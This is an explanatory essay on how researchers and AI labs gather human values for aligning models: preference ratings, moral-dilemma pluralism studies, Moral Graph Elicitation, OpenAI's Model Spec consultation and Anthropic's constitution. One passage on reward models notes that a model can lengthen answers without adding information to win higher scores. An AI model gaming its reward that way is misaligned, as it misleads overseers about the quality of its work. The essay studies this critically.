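Whether people rewarded the qualities they said they valued depended on how the researchers measured those qualities. The researchers first used features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factual content. People who gave a quality higher priority did not reliably reward the matching feature more (the average difference was 0.09 points, which could easily be chance). The researchers then measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response. On this measure, people did favour the qualities they had prioritised, by an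 average of 0.93 points for each standard deviation of priority.

So the first result probably reflects the text features more than people's self-knowledge. The second measure is also limited, because participants who found a model factual usually found it helpful and creative too. But the effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, so a model's general popularity does not fully explain it.

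Concrete requests were more useful than general priorities for predicting the effect of length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would therefore do better to ask about length directly.

A reward model trained on these ratings will give long answers higher scores. This may be reasonable, since participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. But a language model trained to increase its reward can write longer answers without adding information, and the reward model may still score them higher.

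Chen and colleagues also found that personal information hardly improved predictions. A model fitted to everyone's ratings ordered 65.8% of new pairs correctly. Adding the most useful source of information about the individual raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a more flexible model without any personal information raised it by 1.11. People did differ in stable ways, especially over length, but a typical participant had only six conversations. Estimates of the same person's weights from two halves of those conversations had an average correlation of just 0.02. The researchers cite a follow-up, PRISM-X, which brought back 530 participants two years later and found only marginal gains from training on an individual's own preferences. A system personalised on a handful of ratings would therefore mostly fit noise.

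### Matching people where they disagree

A trained system may still give moral advice that reflects only the majority. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested this with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. One person, for example, had refused to help pay for a brother's graduate school. The researchers asked ten language models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had judged it, and measured the gap:

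Δ = | share of people who found the action acceptable − share of the model's answers that did |

The best individual models had an average gap of 0.25. Pooling answers from several models reduced it to 0.22. The gap was small on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed, but rose to about 0.34 for GPT models on the dilemmas that divided people most.

This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a model that always gives the majority verdict will have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do, even if it understands both dilemmas equally well. The result therefore shows that the models' answers varied too little to represent a divided public, but it doesn't show that they reasoned worse about difficult cases. The study tested models such as GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, which were several generations old by late 2026, so the gap may be different for newer models.

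The models' explanations also concentrated on fewer values than people's did. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people's ten most common values.

#### Prompting with human values

The researchers propose a correction called Dynamic Moral Profiling, which works through the prompt and needs no retraining:

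1. They count how often people mention each of 60 values across all dilemmas.
2. They adjust these frequencies for the topic, such as family or work.
3. For each answer they need, they draw a small set of values at random from the adjusted frequencies, with a weight for each.
4. They ask the model to judge the dilemma by those values.

This cut the average gap from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. On 300 dilemmas not used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 points to 11. A similar method based on the broad categories of moral foundations theory brought no improvement.

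But a system with a small gap can still give bad advice. If people split 55 to 45 over whether an action was acceptable, a system with a gap of zero would, at random, tell 55% of users in that position that they had done nothing wrong and the other 45% that they had. Russo and colleagues therefore also tested a version that combined several sets of values into one answer. A hundred participants each compared the combined answers with the ordinary ones on five dilemmas. They found the combined answers clearly more pluralistic but preferred them only 51.6% of the time.

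The human judgments also have limits. They come from a single English-speaking forum whose users enjoy judging strangers' behaviour. Most commenters presumably judged a dilemma only once, so a split among them could reflect either firm disagreement or a dilemma that individuals found close.

### Asking which value is wiser

Other researchers have tried to collect values directly instead of inferring them from ratings. In constitutional AI, developers write principles, and a language model uses them to compare outputs, which replaces many of the human comparisons in RLHF. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft such principles by proposing statements and voting on one another's.

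Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that this process can produce agreement on statements too vague to guide a system, such as "The AI should be fun". They also argue that averaging values discards local knowledge and moral progress, because people need different values in different circumstances and learn over time what matters to them.

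Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts with a specific request to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about a possible abortion. An interviewing chatbot asks each participant what the response should take into account. If the participant answers with a slogan, the interviewing chatbot asks about meaningful choices they have made and what they paid attention to. It then writes a "values card" listing those considerations.

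Participants next compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that context. The researchers define value A as wiser than value B for a person if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need B in that context. A may capture what really mattered about B, or it may balance B against something else. The judgments form a network called the moral graph, in which arrows lead from each value to wiser ones.

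Two of the values collected, from opposite sides of the abortion debate, show why this can reduce conflict. One was to encourage the person to make her own choice without pushing any agenda, and the other was to help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. A single reply could do both. The method helps less when only one side can get what it wants, as when two patients need the same kidney.

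The researchers tried the process on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three divisive requests. Of the participants, 89.1% felt that it had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

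These figures are good evidence that people accepted the procedure, which matters if developers want the public to regard a system's values as legitimate. They don't show that participants would produce the same cards or comparisons a week later. A chatbot wrote the cards, and people may approve of a flattering, well-written description that doesn't match how they choose. Participants also said the process left them with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. They may have discovered values they already held, or formed new ones during the interview. A second interview a few weeks later, in a different style, would help show which.

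Approval of the graph also does not show that a system built on it would behave well, because Klingefjord and colleagues left the training step to future work. Judgments about which value is "wiser" are pairwise comparisons, so order, wording and circular preferences can affect them too.

### Public input at the laboratories

A year later, OpenAI published *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultation in which people ranked AI responses rather than compared values. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which opinions might differ, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave.

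People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an automated process turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest.

An agreement rate of 80% is hard to judge without knowing how often participants would repeat their own rankings. If they would do so only 80% of the time, the agreement rate could hardly have been higher. The reasoning model had also learned from data on human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec.

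The company focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It also did not ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant. Participants judged each prompt separately, without weighing one principle against another, so the results are little evidence of how they would make trade-offs. For example, someone could favour allowing erotica without having considered the safety of children.

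OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that public feedback has led to many changes to the Spec, but that staff from across the company approve the final text. It also argues that more intelligent models will still need such guidance, because intelligence alone does not determine which ethical trade-offs to make.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said that current models did not yet fully reflect the document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If so, they share the weakness of the easy kidney comparisons, where one patient was at least as good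 on every feature. Nearly everyone agrees on the answer, but it reveals little about how to settle a conflict.

Anthropic relied more on selected reviewers for the constitution it published in January 2026, which it describes as a crucial part of how it trains Claude (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that the company consulted more than a dozen outsiders, including legal scholars, a California judge and a Vatican official. One of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that the company does not present the document as "flowing from the governed". Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, told W Magazine that she hopes to widen consultation to the major religious and political groups in the United States, and then to other countries (*Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*).

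Anthropic has also surveyed the US public and interviewed 81,000 Claude users. It describes the interviews as a study of how people use Claude and think about AI development, which is a different question from how a chatbot should resolve a particular conflict between values.

A dozen reviewers can find gaps and bad arguments that a survey would miss, but they are too few to show how the public would weigh two values. A survey of 1,000 people can give a rough idea of that if it includes trade-off questions and repeats some of its questions.

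### What to do with an unstable item

Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer one answer to a moral question and 45 prefer another. They may be unsure because the choice is close, or they may hold firm, opposing views, and the best policy depends on which is true. To find out, a developer should ask the same people again before deciding how to train on this item.

**Averaging** the answers works well when people mostly agree on a question but make random errors. It is also acceptable when people find two answers almost equally good, since they lose little if the system always gives one of them. It is much harder to defend when people hold firm, opposing views, because training can turn a 55% majority into an answer that the system gives almost every time.

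**Leaving an item out** makes sense for scores of a plain greeting, or for a question that annotators misread. But users may still ask about the omitted item. The system will then answer based on what it learned from other items, and the developer will be less able to predict the answer. Leaving out disputed items also removes the evidence that people disagree. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, discarding undecided answers gave less accurate weights than forcing people to choose. Removing whole annotators is riskier, because it can shift the verdict on items where their answers were sound.

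**Show the disagreement or ask.** When people firmly disagree and the user wants advice, the system can explain the main positions and ask what matters most to the user. If the disagreement is about style, a direct question such as "Would you like a shorter answer?" may be enough. Developers could also offer several default settings, an idea OpenAI mentions for future work. This policy respects stable differences better than the other two, but it can become tiresome, and participants in the Reddit study only slightly preferred answers that covered several views. The wording of a question and the order of its options can also influence the user's reply, so developers should test these questions as carefully as they would a survey.

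Asking also requires someone who is entitled to decide. A person choosing whether to help pay for a brother's degree can decide for themselves, but a patient waiting for a kidney can't decide for the other patients. A self-driving car has no time to ask, and its passengers have no special right to decide who should be at risk. In such cases the developer or a public body has to adopt a rule in advance. If people still firmly disagree about the rule when asked repeatedly, collecting more ratings won't produce a consensus, and whoever adopts the rule should publish how divided people were and the reasons for the choice.
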